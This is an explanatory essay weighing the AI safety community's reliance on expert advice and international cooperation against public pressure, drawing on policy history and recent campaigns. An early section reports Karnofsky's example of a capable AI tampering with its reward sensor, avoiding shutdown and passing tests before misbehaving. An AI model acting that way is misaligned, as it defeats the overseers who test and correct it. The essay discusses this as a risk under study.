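# Was the AI safety community wrong to rely on expert advice and international cooperation?

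## What the community bet on, and why

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and officials whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many members arrived through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, or through rationalist forums, chiefly the website LessWrong. From the mid-2010s, and especially from 2023, the community sought political influence mainly by advising officials as impartial experts and by promoting agreement between states. Critics inside and outside the community say it neglected domestic political power. Defenders reply that its approach built institutions that no other approach would have built, or that the alternatives were worse.

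### A small field with few funders

The community most fears losing control of AI. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* explains that a machine far more intelligent than people could use that superiority to gain a decisive advantage. If its behaviour clashed with human well-being, it could threaten humanity's survival, even without consciousness or ill will.

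Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave an example of how this might happen. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward. One that plays Atari games receives the score as its reward, so it learns to play well. A more capable system acting in the world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then avoid being switched off. It could pass its tests beforehand, because the behaviour would appear only once the system was sophisticated enough to carry it out.

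Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, listed four sources of catastrophe: misaligned superhuman systems; a great-power war that AI provokes or accelerates beyond human control; totalitarian rule that lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors would make hard to overthrow; and a slow erosion of values as competitors give up what they care about to avoid falling behind.

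The field was tiny when it formed its political habits. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe described his Oxford governance group as "almost a dozen of us". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) reported meeting two "sister organisations" at a conference in California that January, one from Oxford and one from Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a long-standing donor to the field, spoke there as a co-founder of CSER.

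The money also came from a few donors. The largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky helped to lead and which drew on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A news item of that autumn, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put its total giving on AI risk at about $7.5 million, of which $5.5 million went to one new centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy later counted more than 240 grants in its AI programme. Elon Musk supplied most of the money for an early grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014. The FTX Foundation of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried joined the donors in 2021 and collapsed with his exchange in November 2022.

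The donors and recipients overlapped. Dafoe's group, GovAI, thanked Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its funders (GovAI 2018), and Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute. In a field this concentrated, one funder's view of politics could spread widely. Karnofsky wrote of a risk that an "echo chamber" was distorting his organisation's thinking.

### The bet and its rivals

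A group that wants to change what governments or companies do needs a theory of influence: an account of how its actions are supposed to have that effect. The bet is the AI safety community's choice to put most of its political effort into expert advice and international cooperation. (Karnofsky used the same word in 2016 for something narrower, the large share of senior staff time that Open Philanthropy was about to spend on the cause.)

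The expert strategy, one half of the bet, means giving officials trusted technical advice and placing knowledgeable people in public bodies. The premise is that officials fail to act mostly because they do not understand the danger. The strategy's best-known products are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. The cooperation strategy, the other half, seeks shared rules, assessments or agreements among states, including through the international AI summits that began in 2023. Both strategies seek influence through access to decision-makers (an inside game) rather than through public pressure and elections (an outside game).

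The rival outside-game theory focuses on domestic politics. On this theory, officials often understand the issue well enough but lack a reason to act, so campaigners have to raise its salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes rather than whether they support it in polls. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the best safety practices have been known from the start, but companies under competitive pressure don't adopt them, so someone has to enforce them. The essay cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety group. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. These are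 one researcher's guesses and depend on his view of the technology. The rival theories overlap, since political will is meant to lead to an international agreement, and much of the disagreement is about what has to come first.

Company self-regulation leaves decisions to the companies that build AI. Its main tool is the frontier safety policy, a company's published rules for what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. Coalition-building means seeking allies among people with other complaints about AI, such as parents worried about chatbots or workers worried about their jobs, because few people are worried about catastrophe.

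### Why influence at the top looked better than numbers

The case for keeping effective altruism small and elite built up in essays and working guidelines rather than through a single decision, and *EA is elitist. Should it stay that way?* states it most bluntly. Bill Gates had roughly $79 billion and the median American had $44,900, so the movement would have to recruit more than a million ordinary Americans to match his wealth. The essay likewise argued that spending a hundred hours to win over one Angela Merkel would do more than spending them on a hundred typical recruits. It concluded that effective altruism should not try to be a mass movement like Occupy Wall Street and should look more like the scientific revolution, in which a small number of people had an enormous effect. It predicted that most readers of the forum would already agree.

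Some did not. One commenter pointed out that the top 1% of Americans earn only a little over a tenth of post-tax income, and another replied that they hold 43% of the wealth. The exchange stayed on money, where the essay's arithmetic works best because a billionaire's dollars all add to the total, whereas in elections each person has one vote. The essay's only estimate of political influence was a guess that Hillary Clinton had at least ten times as much as the average American.

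*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) made a more careful argument. It describes people by how much they know about a movement (awareness) and how well disposed they are to it (inclination), and considers what happens when publicity raises the first but damages the second. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people would eventually reach a million, and a controversial stunt brings in 300 recruits but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. That 1% is only 100 people today, but 10,000 once the movement reaches full size. Over a period that includes the twenty years after growth levels off, the stunt loses the movement more than twice as much work as it adds.

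Cotton-Barratt also concluded that a small, highly favourable group with no opposition may shift policy better than a larger group with vocal opponents. In a November 2017 foreword, he added that big movements take a lot of effort to coordinate, so the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

In his model, the advice reverses if work done early is worth much more than work done late, because awareness then matters more than inclination. People who expect transformative AI within a few years are in roughly that position, since they have no twenty-year plateau in which to make up for what caution lost them. In 2015 few people in the community thought they were in that position. A year later, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

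*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) sets out the worry about distortion most fully. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, published it. Fidelity here means how accurately an idea is passed on. Vaughan's example was "earning to give", the proposal that some people should take well-paid jobs so that they can donate. Its originators had presented it in a philosophy paper and a hundred-page thesis, with qualifications about who would otherwise have held the job and what else the person might do, but newspapers ran it under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

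Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much depth it allows, how much feedback the speaker gets and how open people are to changing their minds in that setting. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* ranks a long private conversation near the top. A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four tests, partly because politics is "a very bad environment for updating". This reasoning made the Centre for Effective Altruism more sceptical of mass media, and its *Models of Community Building* later listed the idea among its working models, alongside Cotton-Barratt's. Kaj Sotala disagreed at the time, arguing in *An argument for broad and inclusive* (2017) that a civilisation in which the core ideas had spread everywhere would do far more good than one with a small group of dedicated specialists.

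Cotton-Barratt and Vaughan drew their running examples from global poverty and careers, not AI policy. Karnofsky applied the same caution to AI, and as a funder he could act on it. He wrote that raising the profile of the risks could produce crude or inaccurate coverage, which could in turn bring "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". It might also turn AI researchers against the whole subject. He thought that regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing useful systems or by driving research underground or abroad. He wanted institutions that could give credible analysis of when government should step in, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against intervention.

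So he courted scientists. Over a couple of months, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, seeking out sceptics, and held 25 of them. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior staff at private labs. He mentions voters only as an audience that the press might mislead.

Accounts of why the community avoided publicity usually include two further fears, which the early record supports less directly. One is that AI would become a partisan issue. Cotton-Barratt's advice to avoid needless controversy where "building political consensus will be useful" comes close to this fear, since if one American party adopts a cause, the other may vocally oppose it. The other fear is that publicity would speed up development by showing governments and investors how much they could gain from AI. Karnofsky stated nearly the opposite worry,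 that publicity would lead governments to slow AI down too early. The acceleration argument fits better with Dafoe's concern about racing, because a state that starts to see AI as a strategic advantage has a reason to hurry.

Dafoe also gave the reasoning for the cooperation strategy. He treated the dangers as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and noted that these would "spill across borders and generations". Safety work takes time and money, so a lab or country that fears losing a race will be tempted to skimp on it, and no single government can remove that temptation for the rest. He thought the right institutions were plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. He had already told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that much work would be needed "to design and enact effective global AI policy".

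His agenda did have a chapter on domestic and mass politics, with a part on public opinion and regulation, but it treated the public mainly as a subject of research. However, when he asked what advice the field could give at key moments, he named publics as recipients alongside labs, governments and NGOs, so the later neglect of domestic politics can't be explained by nobody having thought of it.

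The California conference that CSER had attended produced Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements on how to develop AI. They cover both halves of the bet, expert advice and international cooperation. One principle is that there should be a "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers". Another is that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and the last is that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

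According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted the Asilomar principles from existing reports, then surveyed the invited guests, who were leaders from universities and industry. They revised the draft, put it to small groups and polled everyone, keeping only the principles that at least 90% supported. This procedure is good at finding what experts can agree on, but it gave companies no reason to comply once compliance became expensive.

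### The plan in 2024

By 2024 the community had large companies and working models to deal with, and at least part of it had a more definite plan. *Have we already lost?*, a LessWrong series from April 2026, reconstructs that plan from memory. Its author helped write the blog post that set out the idea of Responsible Scaling Policies.

The first step in the plan was to gain time. Companies would make conditional commitments to stop scaling their models if tests showed dangerous capabilities, and governance would add red lines that no developer should cross. A less attractive way to gain time was for one developer to get far enough ahead to use some months of its lead for safety work. Researchers would then use AI systems as labour for safety research. The systems had to be capable, but not too capable, and the methods for keeping them aligned or under control could be improvised, as long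 as they worked for models that might double or triple a researcher's output. In the last stage, people would use this AI labour to develop technical and policy solutions for superintelligence. The author recalls that this stage got the least thought and that many hoped to "wing it".

The plan depended on three assumptions. The first was that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that there might be enough political will for promises that took effect only once the danger was clear. The second was that human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI. The third was that people could specify the open problems well enough for AI systems to work on them.

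The community accordingly put people and money into Anthropic, as a place to do research, pioneer voluntary commitments and gain a say in decisions. It also put talent into evaluations, the tests that conditional commitments depend on. These were also meant to build political will. Other researchers worked on controlling current models, or explored methods such as mechanistic interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) that AI labour might one day complete. The author says the community largely carried out the plan.

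This recollection was written quickly, two years after the fact, and it only partly fits the bet. The plan it describes relies mostly on companies. Governments have a role in the red lines and in the neglected final stage, and voters have almost none. The plan may also represent fewer people than it seems to. One reader commented that it felt like "the Constellation Plan", after a shared research centre in Berkeley, and not the plan of the whole field. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had put much of its effort into making sure that other plans could exist. The 2024 plan is therefore good evidence of how one well-connected circle thought, but weaker evidence about advisers in London or Brussels, or about the activists who were already protesting.

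### Turning points since 2023

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: Heads of leading AI companies join scientists in a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy.
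- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 21–22 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promise to publish frontier safety policies.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models that had broad public support, according to *Have we already lost?*.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election, which for the author of *Have we already lost?* put AI governance on "hard mode".
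- 10–11 February 2025: The Paris summit drops "safety" from its name, part of the turn that Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, laments.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, an early attempt at preemption (a federal override of state law).
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the case for stopping to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews.
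- Autumn 2025: The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support; more than 100,000 people sign.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order directed against state AI laws.
- 27 February 2026: The US government declares Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the company refuses two military and surveillance uses, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts.
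- 9 March 2026: Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directs state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harms from AI companions.
- Spring 2026: An attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes soon after a Stop the AI Race protest; the activist group PauseAI condemns it, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports.
- By April 2026: Anthropic has made its Responsible Scaling Policy substantially less strict, by the account in *Have we already lost?*.
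- April 2026: Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, which *Have we already lost?* counts among the events making the risks concrete.
- 28 September 2026: Ministers and UN officials at a New York forum, which the Future of Life Institute co-sponsors, call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November.

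## The case for experts and cooperation

Defenders of relying on expert advice and international cooperation argue that catastrophic risk from AI is technical and unfamiliar, so officials cannot judge it without help. They expect officials to believe advisers who have nothing to gain from their conclusions. They also say that as long as few voters care about the subject, political parties have no reason to fight over it, and officials can act on good advice quietly. The harm also crosses borders, as Dafoe argued, so the advice has to reach several governments at once. The case depends on all of these claims, and some have much better support than others.

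### How experts come to shape policy

The best-known account of how expert influence works comes from the political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and standards for judging whether a claim is sound. They also pursue a shared policy project because they think it will improve human welfare.

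In this account, experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. A government that cannot tell what a policy will do may not know where its interests lie. Experts explain what causes what, rule out options that will not work, and sometimes lead the government to want something new. If they also win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of routine policymaking, and cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible. Officials often turn to experts only after a crisis, because they don't always notice how little they understand.

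The claim that officials lack knowledge of AI has reasonable support. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict technological change, cites testimony to Congress by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Toner said that policy discussions often treated artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across many tasks) as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursued it seriously.

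Some people in the AI safety community take the claim much further. They think that nobody in charge wants to kill everyone, and that leaders race because they wrongly believe racing makes a good outcome more likely. On this view, the task is to explain the danger to leaders rather than to defeat them. But explaining it can backfire, because an official who hears that a superintelligence could topple governments within hours may conclude that his own country should get one first.

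Haas was more cautious about the influence of knowledge. Some of his contributors expected confused leaders to defer to credible experts, while others expected leaders to accept only advice that served their existing goals. He noted that earlier research on science policy had found small, temporary effects at best. Governments had also become less willing to coordinate on technical matters once they noticed the political drawbacks.

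His theory also doesn't require experts to be disinterested, since members of an epistemic community openly want a particular policy. Unlike a lobby, they would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. In the dispute over whaling, this willingness to withdraw separated the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists. The AI safety community would find this test hard to pass, because its central fear concerns systems more capable than any yet built, and little that happens before such systems exist could clearly prove that fear wrong.

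A study in the same collection lends some support to the claim about low-salience issues. John Ikenberry examined the British and American economists who helped design the post-war economic order, and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from what Haas calls the "political whirl". When the evidence was ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tended to decide the outcome.

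All this rests on a narrow body of research. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most studies looked at single cases, usually involving scientists. A single case can show that experts influenced a treaty, but not how often experts try and fail.

### The ozone agreements

The ozone agreements are the defenders' best precedent. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut them. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit to a transnational group of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers, who gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both work out their policies.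 In his view, the group affected the timing and strictness of the controls.

A diagram based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, alongside scientists such as Sherwood Rowland, Mario Molina and NASA's Robert Watson. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. If the epistemic community includes people who ran the negotiations, it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from its knowledge and how much came from its members' government positions.

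Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, argues instead that the scientists who mattered most were open campaigners. Rowland demanded a ban on CFCs in spray cans. He also coined the phrase "ozone hole" and, after the hole was discovered in the mid-1980s, demanded a general ban. Many colleagues had considered him an extremist. American environmentalists won so much attention in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

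Scientific agreement did play a part. Watson saw that industry was exploiting the differences between six assessments of the ozone layer, so he led scientists in producing a single one in 1986. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Grundmann concludes that public alarm did more than consensus to bring about the controls.

He thinks the founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, learned the wrong lesson from this. They copied the joint assessment but left out the campaigning. The panel's scientists mostly stayed within the official consensus to protect their credibility, and in 1999 the heads of one working group told authors to answer press questions about a draft with "no comment". Sceptics spoke more freely. At The Hague in 2000, governments broadly agreed on the science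 but could not agree on how to cut emissions. Frank Loy, who led the American delegation, said that nations could negotiate only what they believed they could ratify at home.

Grundmann calls his lesson speculative, and his figures support it only weakly. In his database, American news outlets ran 160 major climate stories around the Berlin conference of 1995 and 1,640 around the Kyoto conference of 1997, but the Senate still did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Press attention is evidently not enough either, at least when regulation would cost powerful industries a lot.

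*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) points out that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution, which put companies at the centre of events. When Du Pont, the market leader, changed course, others followed. CFC producers could eventually sell substitutes, although by Grundmann's account these came onto the market only after regulation had forced producers to act. An AI developer that has to stop training more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell, so the ozone case is least helpful for the kind of restraint that the AI safety community most wants.

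### The test-ban debate

The dispute over nuclear testing in the 1950s put expert advice under much greater strain. Tests worldwide rose from 25 in 1955 to nearly 120 in 1958, according to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology. Two of the main questions looked technical: how much harm radioactive fallout did, and whether one country could detect another's secret tests.

Scientists of equal standing took opposite sides on nuclear testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, the British physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that American tests released far more radioactivity than the United States reported, and press coverage of his findings increased public outrage. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling launched an appeal for a complete test ban, which 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. The following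 year he debated Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Teller thought fallout was much less dangerous than falling behind the Soviet Union. Physics and chemistry could narrow the disagreement about fallout, but they could not determine how much risk to health was worth accepting for better weapons.

President Eisenhower wanted a test ban. The archival history *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* describes continual resistance from his early advisers, above all Teller and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) describes how other scientists gained direct access to the president after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. By April 1958 a new science advisory committee was advising that a satisfactory agreement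 to stop testing would be greatly to America's technical advantage. The shock of Sputnik fits Haas's theory well. But the advice changed largely because the president was now listening to different scientists, which weakens the hope that expertise will settle a question by itself.

The quarrel soon became public. Time magazine reported that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to resume some tests, and that a member of the science committee had argued back in an interview. In private, opponents of a ban treated the earlier politics of the physicists Isidor Rabi, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher as a reason to discount their technical judgement, saying that the three had opposed the hydrogen bomb and that their advice had always been wrong. They also argued that new data showed explosions of up to 20 kilotons, larger than the Hiroshima bomb, could escape detection.

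Scientists also split by country at a technical conference in the late 1950s. Soviet and American experts disagreed about what their instruments could detect, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data, according to *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998). Barth traces the 1963 treaty's exclusion of underground tests to this dispute, because the two sides could not agree on how to detect small underground explosions. An agreement on advanced AI would raise the same difficulty, because each government would have to trust some method of finding out what the other was training.

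Defenders can point to a more encouraging study from Haas's collection, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992). It found that America's arms-control experts were several factions with some common ground against shared rivals, yet they still played a key role in spreading the idea of arms control internationally. Experts evidently don't have to be unanimous to have influence, but they do need someone in power who wants to hear them. The scientists' direct access to the president lasted only until Eisenhower left office in January 1961. Critics who believe the time for neutral expertise on AI has passed have a similar loss in mind.

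### Racing as the alternative

Some people accept that the harm crosses borders but think the United States should win the race to superintelligence and use its lead to make the world safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His model was the nuclear bargain in which America offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build bombs, and backed the offer with its military power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that denying China advanced chips could leave only the United States and its allies with the strongest models, at least for a while. He added that this temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

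Critics who draw on the study of international relations doubt almost every step of this. To begin with, military superiority does not reliably get a country what it wants. The United States has an economy nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's and spent some $2.3 trillion on the war there, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Most wars are limited, and their outcome depends heavily on how much each side is willing to spend and suffer. (A superintelligence might lower those costs so far that the comparison fails, as the critics partly concede.)

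A bid for dominance may also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Power transition theory holds that the most dangerous periods come when a rising state challenges the dominant one. A rival that expects to live permanently under another country's superintelligence has a strong reason to act before that superintelligence arrives, and allies may drift away from a partner that no longer needs them. If so, the winner could be left with only military threats to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

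How long a lead would last depends on whether there is a sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence. If there is, whoever reaches superintelligence first might be able to stop others from following. If progress is gradual, whoever is behind will also have dangerous systems, and will have time to catch up. The critics think gradual progress is at least as plausible, but they accept that if there is a sharp break, it would be better for the United States to reach superintelligence before China.

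They also find the Cold War less reassuring than Aschenbrenner does. The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 22 times when nuclear weapons were nearly used. Even a 1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century, if each year's risk is independent of the last. A race for superintelligence might take years rather than a century, and the same annual rate gives a risk of just under 10% over ten years. But the annual risk in such a race might be higher than 1%.

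The critics' alternative does not require the two powers to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union flew a joint space mission in 1975 while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads. Governments could likewise keep some controls on chip exports while setting up crisis hotlines and developing methods, modelled on nuclear inspections, to verify large training runs. They could also focus on particular dangers, such as the unrestricted release of the most hazardous models, instead of treating all AI progress as a threat to national security. The critics admit that norms form slowly and that there may not be enough time.

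This is a stronger argument against racing than for the possibility of cooperation, since a race can be disastrous even when neither side can get out of it. A government that expects others to press ahead will see doing the same as its least bad option, especially if it believes it can control what it builds. It has a reason to stop only if it believes that the technology would endanger its owner as well, and that its rival believes this too. That is the defenders' best reason for pursuing expert advice and international cooperation together, because scientists who work across borders are among the few people who could convince both governments of the same facts. Whether Washington and Beijing were ever open to this has to be judged from the diplomatic record.

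### Who decides what counts as safe

Another objection would stand even if relying on expert advice and international cooperation worked perfectly. When officials defer to experts, voters usually have no say in who the experts are or which dangers they should study.

Within two weeks of the extinction statement of May 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited it as a warning from "scientists and experts" that the world had to take seriously. Fisher and Severini object that this made a divided field look united. Experts disagreed about whether AGI would be a threat or a benefit, and about whether it would transform society at all. Fisher and Severini argue that the second disagreement depends largely on beliefs about history and technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Geoffrey Hinton, the most eminent signatory, has attributed the difference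 between optimists and pessimists to temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed".

Surveys of experts can hide the same problem. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which shaped elite opinion about the risk, relied on polls to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. In one survey that Fisher and Severini examine, only 31% of those approached replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who think AGI is a serious subject are more likely to attend such conferences and answer such surveys.

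Rapid progress since the two scholars wrote in January 2025 has undercut much of the sceptics' evidence they describe, including doubts about whether AI could speed up research. The people whom officials trusted were closer to the truth about the arrival of powerful AI than many of their critics were. But a government can't decide which risks to accept, or who should bear them, just from a good forecast of what AI will be able to do, and the call for a broader idea of expertise is still persuasive on those questions.

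Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies a similar criticism to the International AI Safety Report, the main product of expert cooperation between states. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated its advisory panel. Dobbe notes that the report lists risks from cyberattacks to job losses without explaining how they were chosen or what was left out. He also faults its focus on technical remedies. In system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software hazards for decades, safety depends on the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and rules, so a model can work reliably and still do harm in a badly run hospital. Dobbe acknowledges that the report recognises this approach, but its executive summary leaves it out.

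In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper criticises the AI safety community itself, arguing that technically trained people have favoured the problem they know how to work on, getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which already does what its users want. Power stations generate electricity and bombs destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. He adds that the technical framing suits AI companies because it makes people fear the machines rather than the firms that gain power by building them.

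Several readers disputed this. One replied that almost every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competitive pressure, and that prominent organisations had moved into policy. He argued that technical work was necessary but not sufficient. High-security laboratories, he said, were worth inventing even though they do not stop careless scientists from handling dangerous viruses elsewhere, and other people can campaign for their use. Casper answered that he did not object to alignment research itself, but thought the frontier companies and their allies gave it more attention than its usefulness justified. He also thought that progress in it could speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

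Defenders can accept much of this criticism without giving up on expert advice. Advisers can publish their disagreements and separate what they know from what they prefer. Elected officials still make the final choice, though experts narrow it when they decide which options look realistic. Casper's own priorities are more capable government, greater transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters. Governments need knowledgeable staff to achieve these, and supplying such staff is a large part of the expert strategy. His criticism applies more strongly to advisers who treat safety as a problem that researchers can solve once and hand over, because officials would then have little reason to build institutions that can keep checking the companies.

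## The case for public pressure and mass politics

People who favour public pressure think governments have lacked the will to check AI companies, and that more research and better advice will not create it. A government can hire people who know how to do the checking and still not want to use them. Supporters of public pressure disagree about whom to press. Some would speak bluntly to a few hundred influential people, while others want to organise marches, mobilise voters and eventually build a mass movement.

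### Remedies that nobody enforces

The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* belongs mainly to the first camp. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, and asks readers to discount the argument for that reason. The essay starts from measures that specialists already recommend, such as incident reporting, tests for dangerous abilities and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

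Companies have adopted these measures unevenly. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored only 59%. Governments have been slow too. America's AI Action Plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, but according to the essay, no country had made screening compulsory.

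The essay blames competition between companies and therefore calls for enforcement. One reader doubted that existing practices are anywhere near sufficient. The author replied that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but incident reports and safety cases would at least show when current methods were starting to fail.

The essay's estimate of what political will could achieve has fallen since it first appeared. Ryan Greenblatt told the author that he now expected an enforced international agreement to reduce the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 19%, rather than to about 7% as his original figures implied. That is a relative cut of 58% instead of 84%. Both estimates are personal judgments.

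Both figures are estimates of the value of an agreement if governments reached one, not the value of campaigning for one. On the newer figures, a campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by one percentage point would lower the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a percentage point. That would be a large effect for a small organisation, but nobody has shown that any campaign has had an effect that large.

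The author thinks officials have not acted because most of them do not believe the problem exists, and guesses that a majority of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Campaigners share the blame. About ten civil-society groups, most of them signatories of a public call for red lines on AI, sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no risks. They worried that officials who disagreed about a particular danger would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign and then declined.

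The author argues that waiting for a frightening event would not solve this. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, officials became more interested in cyberattacks, but they still asked in meetings whether the whole thing was hype, and they did not start worrying about losing control of AI.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported after the Delhi summit that many people in international policy circles had heard of AGI and dismissed it, partly because they thought of it as an American imperialist idea. If they distrust the people making the argument, hearing it more often from the same people may not help.

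### ControlAI in Westminster

The British campaign group ControlAI has carried out the most direct test of the claim that policymakers are unaware of the danger. Alfour, who devised the group's strategy, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks most AI policy organisations care too much about looking respectable because they act as if policymakers needed persuading rather than informing. ControlAI's strategy is simply to explain the danger to legislators and ask them to take a public position.

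It began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and sent unsolicited messages to MPs and peers. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* cites an early count of 60 meetings and 20 signatures from an interview with Alfour. The AI safety people he told were very surprised.

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the campaign had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. The assessment is by two members of a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who attended a meeting and had not already backed the campaign, nearly half signed afterwards. About three staff members did this work. By August, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent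 AI*, the campaign also had more than 30 supporters in Canada and had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across four countries.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. But ControlAI compares better when the count includes peers and devolved members as well as MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after sixteen months. Unlike ControlAI, the People's Pledge had a popular cause and friendly newspapers.

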